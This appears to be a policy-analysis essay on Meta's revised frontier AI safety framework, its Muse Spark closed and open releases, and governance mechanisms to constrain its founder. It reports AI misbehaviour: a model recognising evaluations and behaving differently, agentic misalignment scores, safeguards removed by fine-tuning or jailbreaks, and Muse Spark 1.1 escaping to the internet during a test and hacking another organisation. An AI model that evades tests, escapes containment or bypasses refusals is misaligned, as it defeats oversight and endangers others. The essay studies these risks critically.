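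Meta's new baseline for "net new" harm is a bigger improvement, though the company drew no attention to it. The framework covers only catastrophes that people couldn't already cause at the same scale or cost. In 2025 Meta compared the danger with what people could do using existing tools and resources, which could include rivals' models, so the rule was open to risk creep. In version 2, Meta compares it with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a competitor's release doesn't change the baseline.

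Meta partly undoes this in its glossary, which defines an uplift study as an experiment in which the comparison group has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". So Meta decides which catastrophes to worry about by imagining a world without AI, but may then measure a model's contribution against a baseline that includes existing models. If other open models already tripled the small group's chances, a new model of equal ability would show no uplift in such a study. Evaluators could reasonably follow either definition and reach opposite results.

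Meta also made the cyber scenarios broader in one way and narrower in another. The target no longer has to be a network with the best available protection, only one with security typical of its kind, which more models will be able to break. But the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, so an impressive break-in that did little damage would not count.

Loss of control, the new category, covers situations in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta concentrates on the possibility that this could begin with its staff losing the ability to test a model before deployment or to monitor it afterwards. A model has to go through harder tests if it can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours, or if it can hide a second task while doing the one it was given. Meta's example of a passing result is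 at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 per cent on a test of misbehaviour by AI agents. Meta calls these figures illustrative. As actual thresholds they would be weak, because they would let through a model that misbehaved half the time. Still, Meta had no such category in 2025, and it can now strengthen the thresholds.

### What an open release has to pass

Zuckerberg conceded on the podcast that people would strip the safeguards out of an open model, but he didn't say that safeguards had to survive this. Meta adopted something close to that standard in version 2 of its framework. When it tests the mitigations on a model it plans to open, it must consider attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. Meta also commits to training the model in the dangerous subjects before release, to estimate the most capability anyone could get from it.

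Meta's procedure for hacking is fairly specific. Meta begins with simple challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model succeeds less than 75 per cent of the time in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta rates it provisionally high-risk and will not deploy it in that form before finishing harder tests. A complete break-in to a realistic corporate network without setting off any alarms, for example, would confirm the high rating. For an open release, Meta must also run these tests on versions of the model with extra training.

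The provisional rating is probably the best clause in the framework. It rules out release while the evidence is incomplete, whether or not anyone feels that a release would be irresponsible. The 2024 promise left Zuckerberg free to go ahead in that situation.

A strict reading of version 2 would keep most dangerous models closed. Meta may release a high-risk model only after mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate, and for an open model those mitigations have to withstand retraining. Refusals don't survive retraining, as OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss showed. So Meta has no known way to open a high-risk model under its own rule unless it can keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The same model could meet the rule if Meta ran it only on its own servers.

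However, Meta left room for a laxer reading. It promises to "consider" attackers who retrain a model, but not that its mitigations will defeat them. The mitigations have to resist only attacks that are realistic for the release and the scenario, and Meta may take into account the attacker's other obstacles, such as the price of computing power or the lack of a laboratory. Most low-skilled groups wouldn't know how to retrain a model, and an evaluator who favoured release could argue that this makes such an attack unrealistic. But these groups could download a copy that someone else had retrained, and Meta doesn't specify whether its evaluators must assume this.

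Meta's only numerical standard for biological safeguards also suits a hosted model better than an open one. As an example of an acceptable result, Meta gives at least 80 per cent refusals or safe answers on BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The minimum drops to 40 per cent when the requests use common tricks for getting around refusals. Meta says it may require higher scores for riskier models. If a trick works 60 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, someone who tries three times has a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Meta can reduce this risk on its own servers by detecting the attempts and closing the account, but it can't do this when people run open weights on their own computers. They can also retrain the model, which might bring its refusal score close to zero, and Meta gives no passing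 score for a retrained model.

A smaller model might also fall outside the framework, which covers only "Frontier AI". A distilled model might not qualify if it takes little computing power to train and is slightly weaker than its parent. Version 2 narrows this gap by including any model likely to be as advanced as one that Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Muse Spark 1.1 reached the high-risk threshold in July before mitigations, so an equally capable open model should now be covered, whatever its size. A slightly less capable model might not be, even if it could do most of the same things.

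The framework also leaves room for Zuckerberg's view that keeping AI from people is itself dangerous. Meta writes that it will weigh benefits as well as risks when deciding how to deploy a model, and admits that the value of the benefits is partly subjective. The thresholds seem to rule out a high-risk release even if the benefits are large, and Meta doesn't claim otherwise. But benefits could influence Meta's judgement about which mitigations are adequate, and nobody outside the company would be able to trace that influence.

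### Who applies the rules and who can rewrite them

In version 2, Meta makes the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for setting a model's risk level before mitigations. After mitigations are in place, either officer can ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the model, although another clause requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for every deployment. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who must also make sure the director has enough staff, money and computing power.

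Identifying two officers is better than citing an anonymous leadership team, because journalists and legislators now know whom to ask. But neither officer is independent. To refuse a release, the director would have to go against the boss who controls the budget. Zuckerberg has no vote or other role in the framework's decision procedure, but the framework doesn't stop him from overruling or replacing the people who do.

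Employees who think Meta has broken the framework can report it anonymously, and Meta promises to protect those who do so in good faith. All reports go to the internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A complaint that the Chief AI Officer approved a dangerous model would therefore go to the Chief AI Officer, among others. Courts and well-run companies generally try to avoid that arrangement, and Meta could fix it by adding a sentence to the framework that sends such reports to an independent director.

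Meta's board oversees "product and regulatory compliance" in general, but the framework gives it no right to approve a release, receive test results or veto a change in the thresholds. The clause on revising the framework gives the board no role either.

Under that clause, Meta updates the framework at least once every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it. The Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer confirm the new text, and Meta publishes it with a justification. Meta doesn't need outside approval, and it doesn't have to give notice or wait before the new text takes effect. It may also use the revised rules to reassess models it has already tested. The two officers who decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold can therefore also change that threshold.

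Meta announced the April revision in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post published the day after the date in the framework's change log. The post called the new framework "more rigorous" and described the additional dangers, the stronger process for deployment decisions and the new preparedness reports. It didn't mention that Meta had removed "stop development" and "do not release". To learn that, readers had to look in the framework itself, where the change log on the last page states the removals plainly but gives no reasons for the changes.

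Meta had grounds to call the new version more rigorous, since it had widened the framework's scope and fixed the worst problem with its baseline. But a company that wanted the public to rely on its commitments would have disclosed and defended the weakened ones in the announcement.

### Revisions at companies without a controlling founder

Zuckerberg's voting power is probably not the only reason Meta loosened its framework, because Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened theirs too, and neither has a founder with close to his share of the votes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stricter safeguards to more capable models. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reported that the company downgraded the policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. A 2025 revision to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards, on certain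 conditions, if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

So competition seems to be enough to make a company weaken its safety rules, even without founder control. A rule that looked easy to keep when the company was ahead becomes hard to keep once a rival has caught up, and the people who wrote it can usually rewrite it. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

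The frameworks are also weak in similar ways. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve developers on 65 criteria while the first version of Meta's framework was in force. No company earned half the available marks, and vague commitments were common. Much of the criticism Meta deserves for words like "sufficient" and "acceptable" therefore also applies to its competitors.

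A voluntary framework can still affect what a company does. Voss also reported that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error) in August 2026, after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the company's own framework. OpenAI cut off some business customers in the middle of their tasks. If that account is right, it ought to sway sceptics, because OpenAI visibly disrupted its own business to follow a rule it could have rewritten. Meta's framework hasn't yet faced a publicly known test of that kind.

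Founder control probably changes who can resist a revision to the framework. At most companies, a chief executive who wants to drop a safety rule has to worry about directors he can't easily remove. Anthropic's example suggests such directors don't always prevent it, and two or three cases are too few to measure how often they do. Meta's directors would know that Zuckerberg could replace them, and the framework doesn't require anyone to consult them anyway. His control could also help him keep a rule that put Meta at a disadvantage while every competitor was abandoning theirs, but the framework would then hold because he wanted it to, as his spoken promise would.

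### What publication adds

A published framework makes some kinds of breach much easier to notice, so Meta would lose more by committing them. Outsiders could hardly tell what would count as a breach of the podcast promise. Now they can ask whether Meta retrained an open model to find its limits, whether it published a preparedness report, and whether the report supports the rating. If Meta deletes a rule, anyone with both versions can quickly find the deletion. Publication also gives courts and regulators a text to enforce where the law allows it.

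The framework does much less to guard against a mistaken or dishonest rating. Meta chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what counts as sufficient mitigation. If its staff concluded that a retrained model remained at moderate risk, outsiders would see the conclusion but only some of the evidence, because Meta may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details from its reports. They could show that the reasoning was poor, but could rarely show that Meta had broken a rule.

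The reports may also come too late. Under version 2, Meta publishes a preparedness report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which could mean after release. Meta announced a new series of models on 12 October 2026 and made them available the same day (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk with them as moderate or lower. Meta had published a model card with these ratings, but not yet the full report with further safety evaluations.

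That delay is tolerable for a model on Meta's own servers, which Meta can still fix or withdraw, but not for open weights. If Meta moves a model from closed to open release, it has to update the report "promptly", but the framework doesn't require it to publish the update before the weights. Requiring this would delay the release by a few weeks at most, and would give independent researchers a chance to object in time to make a difference.

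Publishing the framework doesn't stop Meta from changing the rules just before it has to apply them. Meta announced version 2 in the same post as its safety report on Muse Spark, the first model of its new family. Nothing suggests that Meta rewrote the framework so that it could release Muse Spark, and version 1.1 also allowed a release once mitigations had reduced the risk to moderate. But if the old rules had blocked the release, the same two officers could have confirmed new ones that week. Meta has not adopted a clause that would delay any weaker rule for six months while letting stricter ones take effect immediately, which would remove most of the temptation to loosen the rules for a particular model.

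## How Meta withheld and then released Muse Spark

Muse Spark was the first model Meta assessed under its rewritten framework. Meta launched it on 8 April 2026 without releasing the weights, then published the weights of a later version in October. These decisions are the closest thing yet to a test of Zuckerberg's promise, because Meta's own staff had rated the model high-risk without its safeguards.

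### What Meta found in April

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, describes three biological and chemical risks. People with little skill might make weapons of low or medium impact, a well-funded group of experts might match the worst known agents, or a group with very large resources might develop a biological agent with capabilities that no existing one has. Meta's testers concentrated on the first two because Muse Spark was then available only in Meta's own products. They put off a full assessment of the third until a future deployment called for it.

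Meta rated Muse Spark without safeguards high-risk because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe. The model did much better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and it scored 55.7 per cent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which a score of 31 beats the median expert. Meta rated it moderate or lower for hacking and loss of control. In treating uncertainty as a reason for a high-risk rating, Meta was stricter than Zuckerberg had been on the podcast.

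Meta then added safeguards. Muse Spark refused 98 per cent of the dangerous biology requests in the BioTIER test. Meta also set up systems to detect people who kept trying and to look for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over a long period. With these safeguards, the testers rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. But Meta can run the detection and long-term monitoring only on its own machines.

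The testers didn't examine what attackers could do by retraining the model, since they assumed that users wouldn't have the weights. They did test a "helpful-only" version, which had never been trained to refuse requests. A downloaded copy with its refusals removed would be much like that version, or more dangerous if the attacker also trained it in biology. The high-risk rating is therefore a fair guide to the risk of releasing Muse Spark's weights in April, and on a strict reading of the framework, Meta had to keep them closed.

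Outside organisations did some of the testing. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Meta followed this up and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities. The security company Irregular ran two of its own sets of hacking tests, which it describes in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Meta reports that Muse Spark scored zero on one set, which consists of multi-stage operations. Another outside team found a handful of ways around the model's refusals, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

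The key decision-makers on risk were the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, the two employees whom the framework names.

### Wang's explanation

The Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg hired in 2025 to rebuild Meta's AI work. Wang told Bloomberg Tech that Muse Spark "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology, according to telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*. The article also says that Meta kept the model closed because it couldn't safely contain these risks in an open release. Wang's quoted words confirm that Meta found a danger, but the reason for keeping the model closed is the article's paraphrase, and Wang may have had other reasons as well.

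Wang probably gave this explanation at least five weeks after the launch. The episode notes for Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), dated 13 May, describe the podcast as the first time he had spoken publicly about the model. Although people can easily find a creditable reason for a decision they have already made, Wang didn't invent this one, since Meta had put the same finding in its April report.

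### A more capable model, then an open one

On 9 July Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1, also closed, and let outside developers build on it through an API. The new version was more capable in most of the areas that had worried the testers. They again rated its biology and chemistry risk as high before safeguards, and for the first time they couldn't rule out a high rating for hacking. It was also much harder to trick. The table gives Meta's published results for both versions.

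| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical knowledge of dangerous microbes | 55.7% | 61.9% |
| ABC Bench, screening evasion | Getting DNA orders past safety checks | 54.1% | 63.2% |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges solved at the first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| BioTIER | Dangerous biology requests refused | 98.0% | 97.7% |
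| StrongREJECT v2 | Attempts that got around the refusals | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions by the model in staged scenarios | 47.7% | 1.1% |

The first three rows measure what the model can do, and the others measure how it behaves. For a model on Meta's servers, the improvement in behaviour might well outweigh the increase in ability. With open weights, an attacker can retrain the model to remove much of the good behaviour while keeping the ability.

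In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, the small model it had distilled from Muse Spark. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and modify it for almost any purpose. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* documentation lists the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, among the supported hardware. Glimmer is cheap to run, so it spreads easily, but a company gives up much less by opening a model of this size than by opening its best model.

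Meta was less forthcoming about its larger models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On the day it launched Muse Wonder, an even stronger model, it had not said whether it would publish those weights either (Constantin, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026). If Meta had a rule for deciding which models to open, it hadn't told outsiders enough to predict its decisions.

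Three days after Muse Wonder, on 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it can run on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. A small company or a fairly rich hobbyist could therefore run a complete copy on their own hardware.

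### What Meta disclosed about the open model

Meta said that Muse Spark Open had received "additional safety post-training", that the results showed strong safeguards, and that the model met the thresholds for release in Meta's framework. The company gave much less detail than it had in April.

| Question | Closed Muse Spark, April report | Muse Spark Open, October announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before safeguards | Probably high in biology and chemistry | Not given |
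| Risk after safeguards | Moderate or lower | Within the thresholds for release |
| Safeguards | Refusals, detection of persistent misuse, long-term monitoring | Extra safety training |
| Tests on retrained copies | None, because users lacked the weights | Not mentioned |
| Who approved it | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Not named |
| Outside testers | Apollo Research, Gray Swan and others | Not named |

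In the announcement, Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". It doesn't appear to have published that report by early December, seven weeks later. In April, Meta had committed to publishing additional reports if it released versions of Muse Spark with a different risk profile. It set no deadline, so the delay doesn't break that commitment. But people had been downloading the weights throughout, and a worrying result would come too late to prevent those downloads.

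Inference can fill some of the gaps. Muse Spark Open was very probably high-risk before safeguards, because versions 1.0 and 1.1 both were and Meta hasn't announced that it removed any dangerous knowledge from 1.2. Wang very probably approved the release, since the April framework requires the Chief AI Officer to approve every deployment. The most important gap is how a retrained copy would perform, which nobody can infer. OpenAI had published results for retrained copies of gpt-oss on the day it released the weights, more than a year earlier.

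Fine-tuning can often cheaply undo safeguards like the extra safety training, as the British AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes. PyTorch announced tools for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on the day of its release, so Meta should have expected retraining from the first day. Most people who retrain a model do so for harmless purposes, such as doing their accounts or writing better code.

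On the model card, Meta says the extra training makes Muse Spark Open "more robust against misuse as a standalone model" and recommends that people who deploy it add their own guardrails (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). A hospital or a bank will probably take this advice, but someone who wants help with a pathogen will ignore both the advice and the acceptable use policy in the licence.

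Meta tested the April and July models under the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, but it cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" for Muse Spark Open. Meta didn't explain in the announcement whether the thresholds changed along with the name. If they did, "met the thresholds" could mean something different in October from what it would have meant in April.

None of this proves that Meta broke the promise. There is no sign that Zuckerberg thought the release was irresponsible, and Meta did carry out an assessment. Whether Meta kept the promise is in doubt only if mitigations have to survive tampering, in which case the answer depends on results for retrained copies.

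### Why Meta might have changed its mind

According to Meta's published results, the danger grew between April and October. If Meta kept Muse Spark closed purely because of the biology finding, it would have needed some other reason to release the weights of a more capable successor six months later.

Better safeguards could be that reason. Meta had plainly learned to train a model that was harder to trick, and it gave the open version more of this training. Lambert thinks the extra training lowered Muse Spark Open's score on a general index of ability by only about one point, which suggests that Meta adjusted the model's behaviour without removing much of its knowledge. He finds it much more likely that Muse Spark Open is a version of 1.2 than a version of 1.3 damaged by safety training, which is what other observers had guessed. But better safeguards can explain the release only if they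 withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. If Meta has achieved this with an 816-billion-parameter model, it has solved a problem that other researchers have not, and it would be odd not to publicise it.

Competition from Chinese open models explains more. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two models that Chinese companies had already released, GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3 in July. Without Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI's Beam, he writes, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. An attacker who wanted the most capable open model would therefore have had little reason to wait for Meta's, which is the marginal-risk argument.

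But Meta could have made the same argument in April. It compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on the steps where weapons projects usually get stuck. One of them scored 56.3 per cent on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, and both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, by 66.7 to 53.3. If Meta had decided by marginal risk, it would have had a decent case for opening Muse Spark at once, but it was more cautious. The April framework's baseline leaves out general-purpose AI, so the arrival of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 made no difference to whether Meta could release its own model.

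Chinese competition also gave Meta a motive unrelated to risk. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States and expects developers in China to build on Muse Spark Open. Lambert has found that developers adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. The market had room for a good American model, and Meta released its weights before Reflection AI or the French company Mistral could release theirs.

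The commercial explanation fits the order of events best. Muse Spark, Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Wonder were each Meta's strongest model at launch, and Meta launched all three closed. It opened Glimmer, which was small, and Muse Spark Open, which two other Meta models had already overtaken. Wang more or less confirmed the pattern when he said, according to Kitson, that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

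Keeping a model closed is worth more to Meta now than it was in the days of Llama. Zuckerberg wants the Muse agent to pay for itself. The Next Web describes a free allowance of roughly 100 million tokens a week (a token is a short piece of text), a subscription for heavier use, and a plan to take a small cut of purchases the agent makes. Business owners can connect the agent to Meta's advertising systems. In his August essay, Zuckerberg also proposed auctioning extra computing power while still offering a free version to billions of people. If Meta published the weights of the agent's model, other companies could host it and charge less than Meta does for the paid service.

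Those reasons are weaker for a model that Meta has already replaced. Under Muse Spark Open's licence, companies that make more than $20 million a month also need a separate agreement before they deploy it, and products built on it must display the words "Built with Muse". Glimmer has no such revenue limit. So Meta could gain developers from the open release, charge the largest users, and keep its best model for itself.

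However, the commercial case for closing the first Muse Spark wasn't overwhelming. Meta had published its best Llama models for years while running a very profitable advertising business. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as strong on some health and multimodal tests but behind its rivals in coding and agentic work, so other labs had less to learn from it than from a frontier model. The biology finding may have been the deciding reason in April, but Meta would probably have kept the model closed without it.

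### How much a closed model proves

Zuckerberg's promise raises the question of whether Meta would withhold a dangerous model even if it lost money by doing so. The April decision does little to answer that question, as a short calculation with illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose 200 companies look like Meta from outside, and 100 of them are restrained, meaning they would accept a financial loss to keep a dangerous model closed. Each of the 200 has just found that its new model is dangerous, and each also expects to earn more by keeping it closed. Of the restrained companies, 95 keep the model closed and five release it because they misjudge the danger. Of the other 100, 80 keep it closed for the money. That makes 175 companies with closed models, of which 95 are restrained. Seeing that a company has kept its model closed therefore raises the probability that it is restrained from 50 per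 cent to about 54 per cent.

In general, if R means that the company would accept the loss and E is what the observer sees, Bayes' theorem gives

**P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / [P(E | R) × P(R) + P(E | not R) × P(not R)]**

How much E should change someone's estimate of R depends on the ratio of P(E | R) to P(E | not R), which is only 95 to 80 here. A critic who began at 20 per cent would end at 23, and an admirer who began at 80 would end at 83, so arguing about Muse Spark would not bring them closer.

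The table applies the same formula to other conduct, starting from 50 per cent each time.

| What the company does | Chance if it would accept a loss | Chance if it would not | Probability that it would accept a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds a dangerous model that is worth more closed | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Withholds a dangerous model that is worth more open | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Publishes outsiders' retraining tests before opening a model | 60% | 15% | 80% |
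| Opens a model first and leaves the full report for later | 30% | 60% | 33% |

The first and last rows resemble what Meta did in April and October. If the two decisions are independent once the observer knows which kind of company Meta is, together they bring the probability to 37 per cent. Someone could reasonably choose numbers more favourable to Meta. Careful companies also publish late, and if they did so as often as careless ones, the October release would leave the probability at 54 per cent. An observer who thought that a company with no scruples had only an even chance of keeping the first Muse Spark closed would put the April figure at 66 per cent, still well below the 90 per cent in the second row.

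For the case in the second row to occur, Meta would have to want to release a model openly and then decide not to. Suppose that a Chinese lab was drawing developers away, and that Meta announced an open release to win them back but cancelled it because a retrained copy did too well in biology. Everyone could see what Meta had given up. Internal records could also show this, though less dramatically. An example would be a memo in which the business side asked for an open release of Muse Spark in April and the safety staff refused.

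Zuckerberg has claimed that Meta delayed its Muse agent for safety. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the product was otherwise ready, so the delay is weak evidence that Meta would give up revenue for safety. The agent also handles its users' passwords, email and payments, so Meta needs safeguards to keep its customers. The Next Web describes a separate store for login details, and watcher programs that call for human review before a payment goes through. Meta has less commercial reason to guard against biological weapons, because most of the people they would kill are not potential customers.

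Outsiders could also learn more from Meta's future closures if it opened its best models whenever the tests found no danger. If a company with no scruples about danger kept only 20 per cent of its best models closed, a closure after a bad test would raise the observer's confidence that Meta has such scruples from 50 per cent to 83. Wang's general policy is to keep Meta's most advanced models closed whatever the tests find. As long as that continues, outsiders will learn about as little from the next closed model as they did from Muse Spark.

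## Boards, charters and trusts that could bind the founder

In August 2026 Zuckerberg offered to give up some of his control over releases. In an essay he signed for Meta, he wrote that it would be bad for him, Meta and the world if any one person decided how to deploy superintelligence. Meta was therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and the job of reviewing whether each release met them.

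Approving the criteria gives directors more power than reviewing releases, because they can reject criteria that are too lax. In a review, they may only be able to point out that a model fell short, perhaps after people have downloaded the weights. Zuckerberg didn't say what would happen if they found that a model had failed. He may have meant that they could stop its release, but he used the word "approve" for the criteria and not for the releases.

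### What Meta has done since August

As of early December, Meta doesn't appear to have published a committee charter, board resolution, bylaw or securities filing that puts the pledge into effect. Companies don't have to publish every board resolution, so the directors may have passed one privately, but outsiders can't rely on it without being able to read it.

Zuckerberg named no committee either. One candidate is the Risk & Strategy Committee, whose job under Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) is to "assist" the board in overseeing risk and strategy. Meta (2026) told shareholders that the committee oversees both business risks and opportunities, so the same directors might be responsible for identifying both dangerous and profitable models. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) gave a different committee explicit responsibility for AI development,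 but Meta reorganised its committees a year later, and the board can reassign such duties at any time.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open 66 days after the pledge. It had renamed its internal risk framework by then, and it said the model had met the framework's thresholds, according to *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026). Its announcement didn't mention the directors. If they approved the renamed framework, Meta has kept the first half of the pledge, but it hasn't claimed that they did.

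Five days later, Zuckerberg's holding companies approved a new corporate charter, which could have included a rule on model releases. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice to other shareholders, gives the company's reasons for the charter and the accompanying share dividend, including raising capital, paying staff, making acquisitions and restricting how Zuckerberg sells his new shares. None of the reasons concerns the safety of AI models. The directors who negotiated with him were responsible for protecting shareholders, and they used their leverage to do that.

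The pledge attracted little comment. Axios' *Zuckerberg* gave it one sentence. The critics quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) attacked his wider vision and didn't discuss the directors. Three days before the pledge, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) had raised the question of governance in a letter to Zuckerberg, questioning how Meta authorised the use of weaker safeguards during testing. The letter followed Meta's disclosure that Muse Spark 1.1 had got onto the internet during a test and hacked another organisation.

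In September Zuckerberg (2026) posted a list of Meta's safety measures, such as hiring outside evaluators, but did not mention the directors. He also argued that competition and liability give each lab enough reason to act on its own. This seemed to put him at odds with other AI leaders, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). If he was right, nobody would need independent directors to approve anything, which is hard to reconcile with what he had written in August.

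He also pointed out in the August essay that Meta isn't unusual, because the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases. This is a fair point about day-to-day decisions. Even directors who can dismiss a chief executive may struggle to keep him out. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. However, Altman needed a revolt by staff and investors to get his job back, whereas Zuckerberg could keep his by signing a document. In 2024, OpenAI also gave a board committee the power to delay releases, which is more than Zuckerberg has clearly promised.

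### One rule in four legal forms

Suppose Meta finishes a powerful model, and testers find that a retrained copy can help a novice make a dangerous virus. Meta has a rule that it won't publish any model's weights until a majority of its independent directors approve, and they refuse. Zuckerberg thinks they are wrong and wants to get rid of the rule. The steps he must take depend on where Meta wrote it down.

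If the rule is a board resolution, a majority of the whole board can rescind it. If the directors won't, Zuckerberg can't rescind it by voting his shares, but he can replace the directors by written consent under sections 141(k) and 228 of the Delaware General Corporation Law. Under federal Rule 14c-2, a listed company must generally inform its other shareholders at least 20 days before an action taken by written consent takes effect. The new board could then rescind the resolution at its first meeting.

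Zuckerberg might find a bylaw easier to remove, even though it sounds more solid. Under section 109, shareholders can repeal a bylaw, so he could sign a written consent, wait 20 days and publish the weights without replacing any directors. But listed companies must disclose changes to their bylaws, so the board couldn't quietly drop it.

Eddie Lampert, who controlled most of the votes at the American retailer Sears Hometown, used these powers in much this way in 2019. A committee of directors wanted to liquidate one of the company's two divisions, and Lampert opposed this. He used written consent to add a bylaw that made liquidation much harder, and removed two of the directors. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in 2024 that a controlling shareholder must not use his votes to harm the company knowingly or through gross negligence, but that Lampert had acted reasonably in blocking the liquidation.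 Zuckerberg would have a decent defence under that test if he believed that publishing the model would help Meta.

An ordinary charter clause takes more work to undo, because section 242(b)(1) requires the directors to recommend its repeal before Zuckerberg can approve the repeal with his votes. If the directors refused, he would have to replace them, wait 20 days, have the new board propose the repeal, and wait another 20 days after approving it.

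A charter clause that only a separate vote of Class A holders can repeal could stop Zuckerberg altogether. Section 102(b)(4) lets a charter require more approval than the law otherwise does, and section 242(b)(4) prevents anyone from removing that requirement without the same approval. Zuckerberg holds almost entirely Class B shares, so he would have almost no say in the separate vote. Even if he converted them all into Class A, he would hold only about 13.4 per cent of that class and would have given up control of everything else. The clause could also exclude his shares from the vote as a safeguard.

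| Form of the rule | If directors agree to repeal | If directors refuse | Shortest wait if they refuse | Delaware law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | They rescind it | He replaces them, and the new board rescinds it | 20 days | §141(k), §228 |
| Bylaw | They repeal it, if the charter lets them | He repeals it himself | 20 days | §109, §228 |
| Ordinary charter clause | They propose repeal and he approves it | He replaces them, the new board proposes repeal and he approves it | 40 days | §141(k), §228, §242(b)(1) |
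| Charter clause with a Class A vote | They propose repeal, he approves it and Class A holders must also approve it | He replaces them, then needs the same three approvals | No limit, since Class A holders can refuse | §102(b)(4), §242(b)(4) |

The delays could matter even where Zuckerberg is certain to get his way. He wrote in August that an advantage of just two months is "incredibly valuable" in AI. In the earlier example, he gains $4 billion from publishing a dangerous model and bears $2 billion of the expected harm. If that gain shrinks steadily to nothing over 60 days, it is worth about $2.7 billion after 20 days, which is more than his share of the harm, so he repeals the bylaw and publishes. After 40 days it is worth about $1.3 billion, which is less than his share, so he has no reason to fight his directors over the charter clause.

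But if Zuckerberg suspected in January that the March model would fail, he could start the repeal while Meta was still training the model, and the wait would not delay its release. The rule would also need to state that a repeal applies only to models that Meta starts training afterwards.

The Class A vote doesn't depend on timing, and low turnout would make repeal harder. If repeal needs a majority of all Class A shares and 80 per cent are voted, more than 62.5 per cent of the votes must be in favour. But the holders bought their shares to make money, and might agree to repeal a rule that was costing them a lot even if it protected the public. Large index funds would have more reason to keep the rule, because they also own shares in most other companies and would lose far more from a catastrophe than from one withheld release.

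Meta could get round a badly drafted clause by merging with a shell company whose charter had no such clause, since section 251 normally lets a majority of the votes approve a merger. In a 1998 case about the company Avatex, the Delaware Supreme Court let a class of shareholders vote on a merger because the class's protection expressly covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Meta's clause would need similar words, and would also have to cover a move to another state and releases by any company that Meta controls.

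### An outside trust

Even if the clause were perfectly drafted, Zuckerberg could keep it and replace the directors who apply it with others who would approve the model. The charter could prevent this by giving Class A holders the right to elect certain directors. Under section 141(k), only those holders could then remove those directors without cause.

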